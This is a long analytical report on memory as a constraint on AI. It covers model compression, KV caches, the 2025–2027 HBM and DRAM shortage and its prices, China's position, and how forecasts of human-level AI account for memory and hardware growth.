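Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces both the memory a model needs and the data it reads per token. GPTQ, a common method, compresses weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy, according to Patel and Singh. It measures how each rounding error affects the output and adjusts other weights to compensate. Intermediate results are harder to compress because in models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few of these values are around 100 times larger than the rest.

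At four bits per weight, the 100-billion-weight model takes 50 GB instead of 100 GB. A single user with a 5 GB cache then gets 291 tokens per second on the illustrative chip instead of 152. With a full batch, total output rises by only 27%, because most of the data the chip reads is KV caches. It may also be hard to compress weights much below four bits, since a model filled to the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured would probably lose information.

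### Smaller KV caches

For long texts, a smaller KV cache helps more than smaller weights do. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × heads that store keys and values × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The number of heads is the easiest factor to reduce, because several heads can share the same stored keys and values. The table applies the formula to a text of one million tokens in a model built like Llama 3 70B, at one byte per number. The last column assumes the model's weights take up 100 GB.

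| Design | Heads that store keys and values | KV cache | Users on the illustrative chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every head stores its own | 64 | 1,311 GB | none |
| Groups of eight share, as in Llama 3 70B | 8 | 164 GB | 1 |
| All heads share one set | 1 | 20 GB | 9 |

Patel and Singh write that models keep most of their quality when groups of attention heads share keys and values, but lose some when all heads share a single set. DeepSeek's compressed cache is about ten times smaller than one in which every head stores its own keys and values, with comparable or better quality.

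Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache a model reads. In Muse Spark Open, some layers read at most 2,048 tokens, or about 0.2% of a million-token text. This saves bandwidth in those layers, but other layers still read the whole text, so much of the cache has to stay in memory. Replacing the cache altogether can make a model worse at retrieval. The Hope model, which does this, scored poorly at finding one entry among many.

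### More than one token at a time

Speculative decoding eases the bandwidth limit because the large model can check several drafted tokens while reading its weights only once. This check uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. The large model rejects drafted tokens that do not fit its own predictions, so quality need not suffer.

Adiletta and colleagues had an 8-billion-weight Llama model draft eight tokens at a time for the 70-billion-weight version, which accepted 4.6 of them on average. Each round reads the small model eight times and the large one once. That is 134 billion weights in total, or about 29 billion per accepted token instead of 70 billion, which would allow a 2.4-fold speedup. Their simulation achieved 1.8-fold. Nesov assumed a threefold speedup when he estimated how large a model could be. At 1.8-fold, his largest model for 2027 would have to fit in two Rubin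 racks instead of four, so it would have half as many weights.

Text diffusion drafts a whole block of text at once and improves it over several passes, instead of writing tokens in order. Ma and Patterson point out that this increases the demand for arithmetic but not for memory. If the 100-billion-weight model writes 256 tokens in 32 passes, each pass on the illustrative chip needs 5.1 milliseconds of arithmetic and 6.3 milliseconds to read the weights. If the two overlap, one user gets about 1,280 tokens per second, eight times as many as with ordinary decoding of a short text.

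Diffusion's advantage disappears once many users share the chip. Its arithmetic alone would limit total output to about 1,560 tokens per second, less than the 2,077 that ordinary decoding achieves with 37 long texts. Diffusion could therefore make it practical to run one fast model without making it cheaper to run many copies.

### An attempt that failed

A mixture-of-experts model would need much less fast memory if it kept using the same experts from one token to the next. *Cacheable by Design?* (Suram, 2026) tested whether training could encourage this. The work began with Qwen3-235B, a 134 GB model, running on a PC with 40 GB of fast memory. The PC had to fetch most experts from a solid-state drive and generated 0.44 tokens per second. In a smaller Qwen model, the next token reused an expert 44% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. A fast-memory cache of the 13.4% of experts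 used most recently could serve 66% of expert requests.

To increase reuse, Suram trained models with 137 million weights and added a penalty to the usual training goal:

penalty = average of (1 − p_t · p_(t−1))

Here p_t lists the probability the model assigns to each expert for token t. The penalty is smallest when neighbouring tokens go to the same experts. Before the experiment, Suram registered the conditions for success. Cache misses had to fall by at least 30%, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, could rise by no more than 1%.

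| Strength of the penalty | Fall in cache misses | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15% | 0.3% |
| 0.03 | 24% | 1.8% |
| 0.05 | 59 to 60% | 2.1 to 3.1% |

No setting met both conditions. Suram also tried to confine each subject, such as code or mathematics, to its own group of experts. Fast memory then served 99% of requests, but perplexity rose by 3.1%, above the 2% allowed for that test. The rise in perplexity did not shrink in a model with 340 million weights, although that model had too little training for the result to be conclusive. *StickyMoE*, a separate study of the same penalty, reported that the penalty could improve perplexity, but its models had at most 22 million weights and were trained on a single type of text.

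Suram made the idea partly work by also changing how the trained model runs. When the best expert is not in fast memory, the model uses one that is, provided it scores nearly as well. Together, the two methods cut misses by about 80%, while perplexity rose by 1.9 to 3.1%. If the same cut were possible in Qwen3-235B, fast memory would serve about 93% of requests, just short of the 95% Suram calculated the PC would need for ten tokens per second. Someone with one gaming card might accept slightly worse predictions for that speed, but nobody has shown that the method works on a model that large.

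### Do developers save the memory or spend it?

Developers can use these savings to run the same model on less hardware, or to run larger models and process longer texts. The sizes of recent models suggest that a good deal of the savings goes to the second use. DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 GB at one byte per weight. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stores its experts in four bits per weight but has 1.6 trillion weights, so it takes up 795 GB, according to Oliveira and colleagues.

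KV caches have followed a similar course. By Patel and Singh's figures, Llama 3 70B needs only a fourteenth as much cache per token as GPT-3. But longer texts have more than outweighed this reduction. GPT-3's cache takes 19.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens, which is more text than the model could read at once. Llama 3 70B's cache takes 42.9 GB at the 128,000 tokens that later versions accept.

Most requests use shorter texts, however. Typical prompts in the records that Li and colleagues used ranged from about 600 to 4,500 tokens, although some of the models they simulated accept a million. The saving remains for short texts. At about 4,000 tokens, Llama 2 7B needs a 2.1 GB cache, while the slightly larger Llama 3 8B needs 0.54 GB.

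Lower costs can also lead people to use AI more. Talpade cites Goldman Sachs forecasts that demand for running AI models will grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, while data-centre capacity grows only 2.2-fold. If larger models and longer contexts bring human-level AI closer, developers who spend their savings on them speed up progress, even though the industry stays as short of memory as before.

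## Can enough memory be manufactured?

Memory makers could easily supply a first human-level machine, even one that stored a byte for every synapse. Factories make chips on wafers, which are discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. At the density Patel and colleagues gave for HBM3, one wafer holds about 1,400 GB, or perhaps 1,000 GB after losses, so that machine's 100 TB would take about 100 wafers. OpenAI reportedly secured up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2025, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. That was about 40% of world output, so the total was roughly 2.25 million wafers a month.

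Large numbers of machines are harder to supply. A billion machines with 100 TB each would use up more than 3,000 years of output at that rate. With 100 GB each, Byrnes's higher figure, they would use up less than four years of output. Production therefore limits how many copies of a capable model and how many experiments companies can run long before it stops them from building such a model.

### From packaging to memory

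An AI chip needs logic dies for arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging to join the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each the four leading US designers (NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon) have used. Packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all the advanced packaging that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could provide. TSMC then expanded its capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and the designers' share fell to 80–85%.

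As packaging became easier to get, HBM ran short. The four designers' share of HBM jumped in early 2025, and in the second half of the year they took nearly all of it. Newer chips also carry more memory. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 GB, about twice as much as the H200. The designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Memory's share of component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025.

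Epoch AI estimates that the same designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025, so they can get more by outbidding phone makers. But almost nobody else buys HBM, so they can only get more of it if more is produced.

For the same reason, a share of over 90% doesn't prove that HBM was scarce, since AI chip designers would buy most of it even in a glut. Better evidence of scarcity is that all three suppliers had effectively sold out, and that customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. The shares are also rough, because Epoch AI infers chip numbers from company revenues and bases the size of the HBM market on Micron's estimates of $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

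### Why does supply respond so slowly?

HBM sales could nearly double in a year because the makers already had DRAM factories and could use more of their wafers for HBM. But a wafer of HBM holds only a third to a quarter as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. Every 10% of wafers moved to HBM therefore cuts total bits produced by about 7%, and the shortage spreads to ordinary memory.

Making more of both requires new factories, but oversupply had recently discouraged the makers from building any. TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?* reports that the industry held 31 weeks of memory inventory in early 2023. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make over 90% of the world's DRAM, lost money on memory that year and stopped building factories.

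Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that he expected no meaningful new memory factories until late 2027 or 2028. SemiAnalysis had argued in 2024 that reasoning models would need long contexts, large KV caches and therefore much more memory. By Patel's account, memory prices took about a year to reflect this, manufacturers took another three to six months to start building, and a factory takes about two years to build. TrendForce expects production at new plants to pick up in the second half of 2027, with substantial output only in 2028. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* projects little relief from SK Hynix's planned plants before late 2027.

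For now, memory makers are short mainly of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where the machines stand. Micron bought a Taiwanese factory that had made older kinds of chips. Patel expects that towards 2030 the tightest limit on AI chips will be the supply of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines from the Dutch company ASML, which print the finest patterns on both logic and memory chips. Stacking memory cells in three dimensions on one die would produce more bits per pass through such a machine, but makers would have to refit their factories, and they don't plan to do that before the end of the decade.

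The three makers can afford to build more factories. A factory costs $15 to $20 billion, according to CSIS. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecast that the three makers would have roughly $300 billion of free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, enough for 15 to 20 factories. SK Hynix made an operating profit of $62 billion in the third quarter alone but planned to spend about $30 billion on capacity in the whole year (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The market-research firm IDC (2026) attributes part of the shortage to "deliberate supply discipline", meaning the makers put profit ahead of volume, but outsiders could not easily tell this from the effects of long building times and caution after 2023.

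### Could AI chips use ordinary DRAM instead?

Dwarkesh asked Patel whether AI chips could switch to ordinary DRAM and run more slowly, since a wafer of it holds three to four times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. Patel replied that bandwidth per wafer matters more than bits per wafer. One HBM4 stack takes up 11 to 13 millimetres of a chip's edge and delivers about 2.5 TB/s. Ordinary DRAM would deliver at most 128 GB/s in the same space.

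If the illustrative chip had eight such connections to ordinary DRAM instead of HBM, its bandwidth would fall from 16 TB/s to about 1 TB/s, but the silicon used for 288 GB of HBM could provide up to 1,152 GB of ordinary DRAM. The table compares the two versions of the chip running the model with 100 GB of weights and 5 GB of cache per user.

| Memory | Capacity | Users | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
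|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 288 GB | 37 | 17.8 ms | 56 | 2,077 |
| Ordinary DRAM | 1,152 GB | 210 | 1,120 ms | 0.9 | about 187 |

The same amount of memory silicon would produce less than a tenth of the output. The chip could hold many more users' caches, but it couldn't read them fast enough.

Serving more users on each HBM chip could save more. Patel thought that Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model to a quarter or a fifth by making it perhaps half as fast, but that nobody wanted a slow model. The illustrative chip has a similar trade-off if it serves 25 users instead of 3. If Patel is right about current practice, providers run much smaller batches than their memory allows, and part of the shortage comes from customers' preference for speed. Higher prices could lead some customers to accept slower models.

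### How far have prices risen?

The surge began in late 2025. That October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised its forecast of the fourth-quarter price increase from 8–13% to 18–23%, and said it would probably raise it again. The table combines that forecast with the increases reported for 2026 and the forecasts EconoTimes reported in November. The last column uses the midpoint of each range.

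| Quarter | Rise in ordinary DRAM prices | Price level (third quarter of 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 (forecast) | 18 to 23% | 1.2 |
| Q1 2026 | 90 to 95% | 2.3 |
| Q2 2026 | 58 to 63% | 3.7 |
| Q3 2026 | 13 to 18% | 4.3 |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | 10 to 15% | 4.8 |
| Q1 2027 (forecast) | 5 to 10% | 5.2 |
| Q2 2027 (forecast) | 3 to 8% | 5.5 |
| Q3 2027 (forecast) | 0 to 5% | 5.6 |
| Q4 2027 (forecast) | 0 to 5% | 5.8 |

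Sales figures point to a similar increase. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $200 billion, 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew by about 4% (TechRadar, *Memory price skyrockets*). The average price must therefore have risen about 4.5-fold.

SemiAnalysis sells data on chip factories and data centres, so Patel has a business interest in people worrying about shortages. But he said in March that memory prices would double again, and according to the table, they will have done so by the end of 2026.

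HBM prices have lagged behind ordinary DRAM prices because most HBM contracts fix the price for a year (Wccftech, *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*, 2026). TechInsights found that by the second quarter of 2026, HBM was selling for nearly the same price as ordinary DRAM. At equal prices per gigabyte, a wafer of HBM earns only a third to a quarter as much, which gives makers a reason to switch wafers back to ordinary DRAM. To earn as much per wafer as ordinary DRAM at $10 per GB, HBM would have to sell for $30 to $40 per GB. TrendForce's 2027 forecast of $24 to $44 fits that range well, so AI chips may keep getting more expensive even after ordinary DRAM prices level off.

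Spending on memory also leaves cloud companies less money for everything else they build. In August, TrendForce forecast that their capital spending would rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. If memory's share of that spending grows from 47% to 68%, as TrendForce also forecast, their spending on everything else will fall by about 9% in 2027. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast of memory revenue for 2027, so the fall may be smaller.

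### When will the shortage end?

TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to stop rising in the second half of 2027 and to fall in 2028. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts this forecast with the makers' own. According to the Chinese business news report *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (第一财经, 2026), TrendForce expects this because buyers are reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028. They are doing so because changes in US policy could slow the building of data centres, and because NVIDIA may change how it finances smaller cloud companies. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow sharply in 2027, with a possible downturn in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*).

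SK Hynix gives a much later date, warning in October 2026 that the shortage could last through 2030. In July, on the day the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq, its chief executive had called 2027 the "worst year" for the shortage, Roach (2026) reported in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*. The company is courting investors and negotiating long contracts, so it benefits if people expect years of scarcity. But it also knows its own orders, and Schoon (2026) reported in *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030* that it had sold out through 2029.

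Some of the memory capacity described as "sold out" may depend on promises looser than long-term agreements. Ganglani reported, citing SK Hynix's own presentation, that such agreements cover just over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Other makers have firm commitments too. Micron has presold at least $150 billion of memory and Samsung has sold its HBM for 2027, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026).

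Some widely repeated figures on the memory shortage are hard to reconcile. Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, cites estimates that supply will meet only about 60% of demand for HBM by the end of 2027. He adds that output would have to grow roughly 12% a year to close the gap, but is expected to grow only 7.5%. Two years of growth at 12% instead of 7.5% would add less than 9% to supply, which would raise the 60% to only about 65%. The figures probably don't match because the growth rates cover all memory and the 60% covers only HBM.

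A similar confusion may explain why near-term forecasts differ so much. Industry sources cited in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expect DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters, while TrendForce expects total supply to grow in 2027. Both could be right if the makers are reserving their output for customers with long contracts and leaving less for everyone else.

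The forecasts also define the end of the shortage differently. TrendForce is predicting the price of ordinary DRAM, while SK Hynix is describing whether customers can get all the memory they want. TrendForce's date for falling prices fits the timetable for new factories, so 2028 seems the most plausible date for the shortage of ordinary DRAM to ease. HBM could stay scarce for longer because it uses so much more silicon. Even then, buyers' costs will be slow to come down. If prices peak at 5.8 times their level in the third quarter of 2025, they would have to fall by more than 80% to return to that level.

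### Can AI companies outbid everyone else?

Before new factories open, AI companies can get more memory by outbidding phone and computer makers. Patel estimated that the price of the 12 GB of DRAM in an iPhone had risen from about $50 to $150. Higher memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory is a larger part of their cost. He expected phone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. TrendForce found that phone and computer makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford by the third quarter of 2026.

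One illustrative chip uses as much memory silicon as 108 to 144 phones with 8 GB each. If phone makers sold 500 million fewer of these phones, the silicon saved would be enough for 3.5 to 4.6 million chips. That is a large reserve, although turning the silicon into HBM also requires stacking and packaging equipment.

But the reserve may already be shrinking. Patel said in March that consumer devices still accounted for more than half of memory demand, but CSIS cites a projection that data centres will take about 70% of output in 2026. If so, buying all of the remaining 30% would give data centres a one-time supply increase of only 43%. Other industries would also resist. In June 2026, American trade groups for carmakers, medical-device makers and others asked the Trump administration to deal with the shortage.

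### Will the shortage turn into a glut?

Memory prices have always gone through cycles. High prices lead every maker to build factories at once, these open at about the same time two years later, and prices collapse. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) lists overcapacity as a risk this time too. Hoarding makes overcapacity more likely, because customers who order more than they need make demand look larger than it is. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, mentions reports of hoarding by buyers ranging from street traders to major manufacturers.

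The flash market already seems to be weakening. Some cloud companies began cutting orders for server memory and solid-state drives in the last quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Other cloud companies quickly took up the DRAM, but TrendForce expects an oversupply of flash and falling prices in 2027. Investors have also become nervous. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen just over half from their mid-year peak, despite record profits.

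Long contracts could soften the next downturn, and TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* argues that the market is becoming less cyclical because most HBM is not a commodity. But contracts help memory makers only if customers can still pay, and many of those customers depend on continued investment in AI. A glut would hurt the makers but let AI developers buy far more memory for the same money. The makers' fear of a glut is also one reason supply is growing so slowly now.

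### What has China done with less?

Chinese developers have had to work with less HBM than their American rivals since early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new US export controls effectively closed the market. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 875,000 AI chips, so the controls did not take full effect at once.

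China also makes its own DRAM. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) forecast that output and revenue at CXMT, the main Chinese producer, would grow much faster than the industry average. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that most of the capacity in China's planned new memory factories should become available within two years. The added supply could lower the price of ordinary DRAM everywhere. It would help Chinese AI chips less, because the HBM they use also depends on advanced stacking and packaging.

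Patel judged in March 2026 that Chinese models had recently been as competitive as ever despite the controls, although Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had widened the gap a little. Efficient designs such as DeepSeek's compressed KV cache helped. DeepSeek introduced this cache with its V2 model in May 2024, before the HBM controls, but earlier limits on chip exports may have encouraged it.

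China is an imperfect test of whether developers need plentiful HBM, because Chinese developers had stockpiles and could also train their models on the output of models built with far more hardware, including their written reasoning. Patel expects this technique, called distillation, to become harder as American companies sell finished work and hide the reasoning behind it.

Patel also expects the difference in hardware to matter more as companies deploy AI on a large scale. He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic would each grow from roughly 2 gigawatts of computing capacity in early 2026 to 10 by the end of 2027, while Chinese developers were growing much more slowly. Anthropic's revenue of $20 billion a year in March 2026 already relied on about $50 billion worth of equipment, and China had built nothing comparable. A developer with little HBM may therefore be able to train a good model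 but not serve it to nearly as many people. Patel thinks China could still catch up if the most powerful AI doesn't arrive until about 2035, because China would then have time to build a complete chip industry of its own.

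## How do forecasts of human-level AI treat memory?

Forecasters usually estimate when human-level AI will arrive by comparing the hardware a mind needs with the hardware people will be able to buy. An influential 1998 forecast gave memory the same weight as speed. Several later forecasts count only arithmetic. Memory reappeared in the calculations in 2024, as a limit on how many AI chips factories can make.

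### One megabyte for every million instructions

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match one retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of a retina, so Moravec calculated that matching its general intellectual performance would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

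Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check because nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply.

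Moravec allowed one byte of memory for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses, or 100 TB. That comes to one megabyte per MIPS, the same ratio he had found in computers since the first electronic ones. A computer with this ratio takes about a second to go through its whole memory. He thought customers kept the ratio stable by weighing whether to spend their next dollar on speed or memory. Apple, for example, sold a series of Macintosh computers that all ran at half a MIPS. The first had an eighth of a megabyte and seemed fast but could run only small programs, while the last had four megabytes and was "intolerably slow".

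Because the ratio of memory to speed seemed stable, Moravec needed to extrapolate only one curve, the number of MIPS that $1,000 could buy. That curve reached the level of the brain in the 2020s. His forecast for speed was about right, since the gaming card that Byrnes chose in 2023 does about 8 × 10^13 operations per second. But 100 TB of ordinary DRAM costs about $1 million at 2026 prices, a thousand times Moravec's budget for the whole machine. Even if the price fell by four-fifths after the shortage, that much memory would cost $200,000.

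The ratio of memory to speed did not stay at one megabyte per MIPS. At that ratio, the illustrative chip would have 10 PB of memory, about 35,000 times its actual 288 GB. Moravec had noticed that specialised machines, such as video processors, had much less memory for their speed, and the same is true of AI chips.

Moravec's emphasis on hardware went against the prevailing view in AI. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought existing computers were sufficient and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In a discussion of the forecast with Hanson and other readers (Moravec and Hanson 1998), Moravec wrote that most human intuition is unconscious and needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge".

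### When storage looked almost free

Grace (2015) returned to the question for the research group AI Impacts. She explained that a forecast requires knowing the price of hardware, how fast that price is falling, how much hardware it takes to do a brain's work, and how much anyone would pay for it. For the amount of hardware, she started with Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS.

AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* then estimated the cost of storing as much information as the human brain. At $30 per TB, storing 10 to 100 TB would cost $300 to $3,000, or at most 7 cents an hour over five years. By contrast, hardware that matched the brain's internal communication would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

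AI Impacts measured communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS). This is the number of edges, or links between points, that a computer follows each second as it explores a large network. The task resembles the way signals travel between nerve cells in a brain along a vast number of connections. It is hard for computers because each edge can lead to an unpredictable place in memory, often in another processor.

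The expensive part of the estimate is therefore partly a memory cost, since it covers latency and scattered reads. The cheap part covers only capacity and assumes hard disk prices, but hard disks are far too slow to supply a processor with a brain's worth of data every second. At the prices forecast for 2027, storing 100 TB in HBM would cost $55 to $100 an hour when spread over five years, roughly a thousand times the cost on disk.

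### Forecasts that count only arithmetic

In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith of the foundation Open Philanthropy published *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. This figure includes no memory requirement. He considered data movement only through what he called the communication method, to which he gave little weight. This method uses estimates such as those in TEPS as evidence about how much arithmetic the brain does.

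How much this omission matters depends on the dispute between Byrnes and Cannell. By Carlsmith's figure, the illustrative chip can do enough arithmetic for ten brains. But if a machine must store one byte per synapse, each brain needs about 350 chips, so counting only arithmetic understates the hardware needed by a factor of about 3,500. If 100 GB is enough, one chip can hold two minds, and the understatement is only a factor of five.

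Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work in her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. The report estimates when we will have transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a system, then projected better algorithms, cheaper computing and larger budgets. Her median date was about 2050.

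Cotra uses the number of weights mainly to estimate training compute, because a model with more weights needs more data and therefore more arithmetic. One of her scenarios bases the number of weights on the size of the human genome, which is less than 1 GB. Her model has no separate term for the memory that holds the weights or the bandwidth needed to read them.

A forecast of the price of a FLOP still makes an implicit assumption about memory, because the price of an AI chip includes its HBM. If memory takes up a growing share of that price, each dollar buys less arithmetic than a trend in processor speed would suggest.

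### Memory as a limit on chip production

In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, which would bring them to 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It compared this increase with the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but did not define a threshold for human-level AI. It estimated the largest training run that each of several limits would allow.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
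|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across the United States | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI accounted for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in its forecast of chip production. It expected AI chip output to grow by 30 to 100% a year, in line with packaging and HBM production. SK Hynix projected that HBM demand would grow by 60% a year, and one analyst firm expected production to grow by 45%. In Epoch AI's median case, a single developer could train on the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. That is more than four times the compute a training run would use if the trend continued, so Epoch AI expected power to run short before chips did.

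There is enough silicon for this much memory. At 80 GB each, 100 million chips would need about 8 million wafers of HBM, or three and a half months of the world's DRAM output at the 2025 rate. If the run used a fifth of all AI chips, all AI chips together would need about a year and a half of output, spread over several years. The constraint from HBM is therefore how fast makers can convert and expand their factories.

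Training runs are still close to the projected path. Training compute would have to grow about 3.8-fold a year from the 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP estimated for GPT-6 Astra in 2026 to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. However, the study measures chips by their arithmetic speed, so it shows how much training they could do but gives little indication of how fast they could run the finished model or generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

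### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and far surpasses people by the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) calculates the hardware behind the scenario and includes memory as a variable in two places.

HBM and packaging limit supply. Dean started from a doubling of HBM production each year and lowered this to 1.65-fold growth because taller stacks are harder to make. He did the same for packaging. Better chips added another factor of 1.35, so total computing capacity would grow about 2.25-fold a year. He thought logic wafers would become the tighter limit after 2027.

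Second, Dean used memory to work out how many AI researchers a company could run. He imagined a large chip, designed by the company itself, with 17.8 TB of HBM and 720 TB/s of bandwidth. A model with 10 trillion weights takes up 5 TB at four bits per weight. He reserved 1.8 TB for other purposes, which left 11 TB for KV caches, enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens each. Each step reads the weights and all the caches, 16 TB in total, so each copy writes 45 tokens per second. A thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies.

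Alternatively, the company could spread each model over ten chips and run only ten copies on them. It would then have 1,000 copies that each write 1,350 tokens per second. For early 2027, Dean chose a point in between, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second.

These figures depend on a small KV cache and very fast links. Dean's model has 250 layers, each 50,000 numbers wide. If every head stored its own keys and values at four bits per number, one copy's cache would take 250 GB, and a chip would have room for only 44 copies. Fitting his 440 copies requires a cache a tenth of that size, which could be achieved by sharing keys and values between heads or by compression like DeepSeek's.

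For the fastest setting, he assumed that communication between chips would not slow the model down. But a model with 250 layers needs about 1,000 exchanges per token. At 6.8 microseconds each, the minimum Erdil used, the exchanges would limit the model to about 147 tokens per second unless it used speculative decoding or faster links.

A shortage of HBM would affect the scenario's date mainly by reducing the total number of chips. Running the AI researchers takes 6% of the leading company's computing capacity in 2027, while their experiments take up to 35%. If memory bandwidth were half as high, the company could run the same number of researchers at the same speed by raising the 6% to 12%. Dean expected a lack of computing power for experiments to be a bigger constraint than a lack of researchers.

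HBM seems to have held back growth less than he expected. He expected 2.25-fold growth a year, but Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled.

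### What do other timing models leave out?

The trend behind many recent forecasts does not include memory. In 2025, the research organisation METR found that the length of software tasks AI could complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take people, had doubled about every seven months. The timeline forecast that accompanied AI 2027 extended this trend. Extending it assumes that whatever made past growth possible, including the supply of memory, will continue.

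Economic models make a similar assumption in how they measure computing power. GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, converts investment into effective compute, which combines arithmetic with better algorithms. It then uses effective compute to estimate the share of human tasks that AI can do. Two companies with equal arithmetic would therefore have equal effective compute, even if one had half the memory bandwidth and could serve far fewer users. Nesov's projection of model sizes is unusual because its central variable is the memory of a scale-up domain.

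*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) gives forecasters a better measure, an index that includes memory and links. Over the past year, a forecast based on 8-bit arithmetic alone would have underestimated the growth in capacity for running agents by almost half.

### How much delay could a shortage cause?

Suppose that human-level AI needs 100 times as much effective compute as developers have today. The hundredfold is only an example, since nobody knows the true figure. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, then

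years needed = ln(100) / ln(yearly growth)

The table shows the result when only computing power grows and when algorithms also improve threefold a year. In the second case, the two growth rates multiply.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Basis | Years without better algorithms | Years with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | long-term trend in training | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 3.3 times | total capacity since 2022 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
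| 2.5 times | capacity sold per quarter since 2024 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 2.25 times | Dean's forecast | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 times | example of a severe shortage | 6.6 | 2.6 |

If growth in computing power fell permanently from 4 times a year to 2 times, the wait for human-level AI would double without better algorithms but lengthen by only about nine months with them. A shortage is more likely to be temporary. If growth falls to 2 times a year for two years and then recovers, computing power ends that period at a quarter of the level it would have reached. The resulting delay is one year if growth returns to 4 times a year, or about seven months if better algorithms raise total growth to 12 times a year.

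The length of the delay doesn't depend on the assumption that human-level AI needs 100 times today's effective compute, as long as it hasn't been reached by the time growth recovers. If it needed 10,000 times as much, a two-year slowdown would still delay it by one year or seven months.

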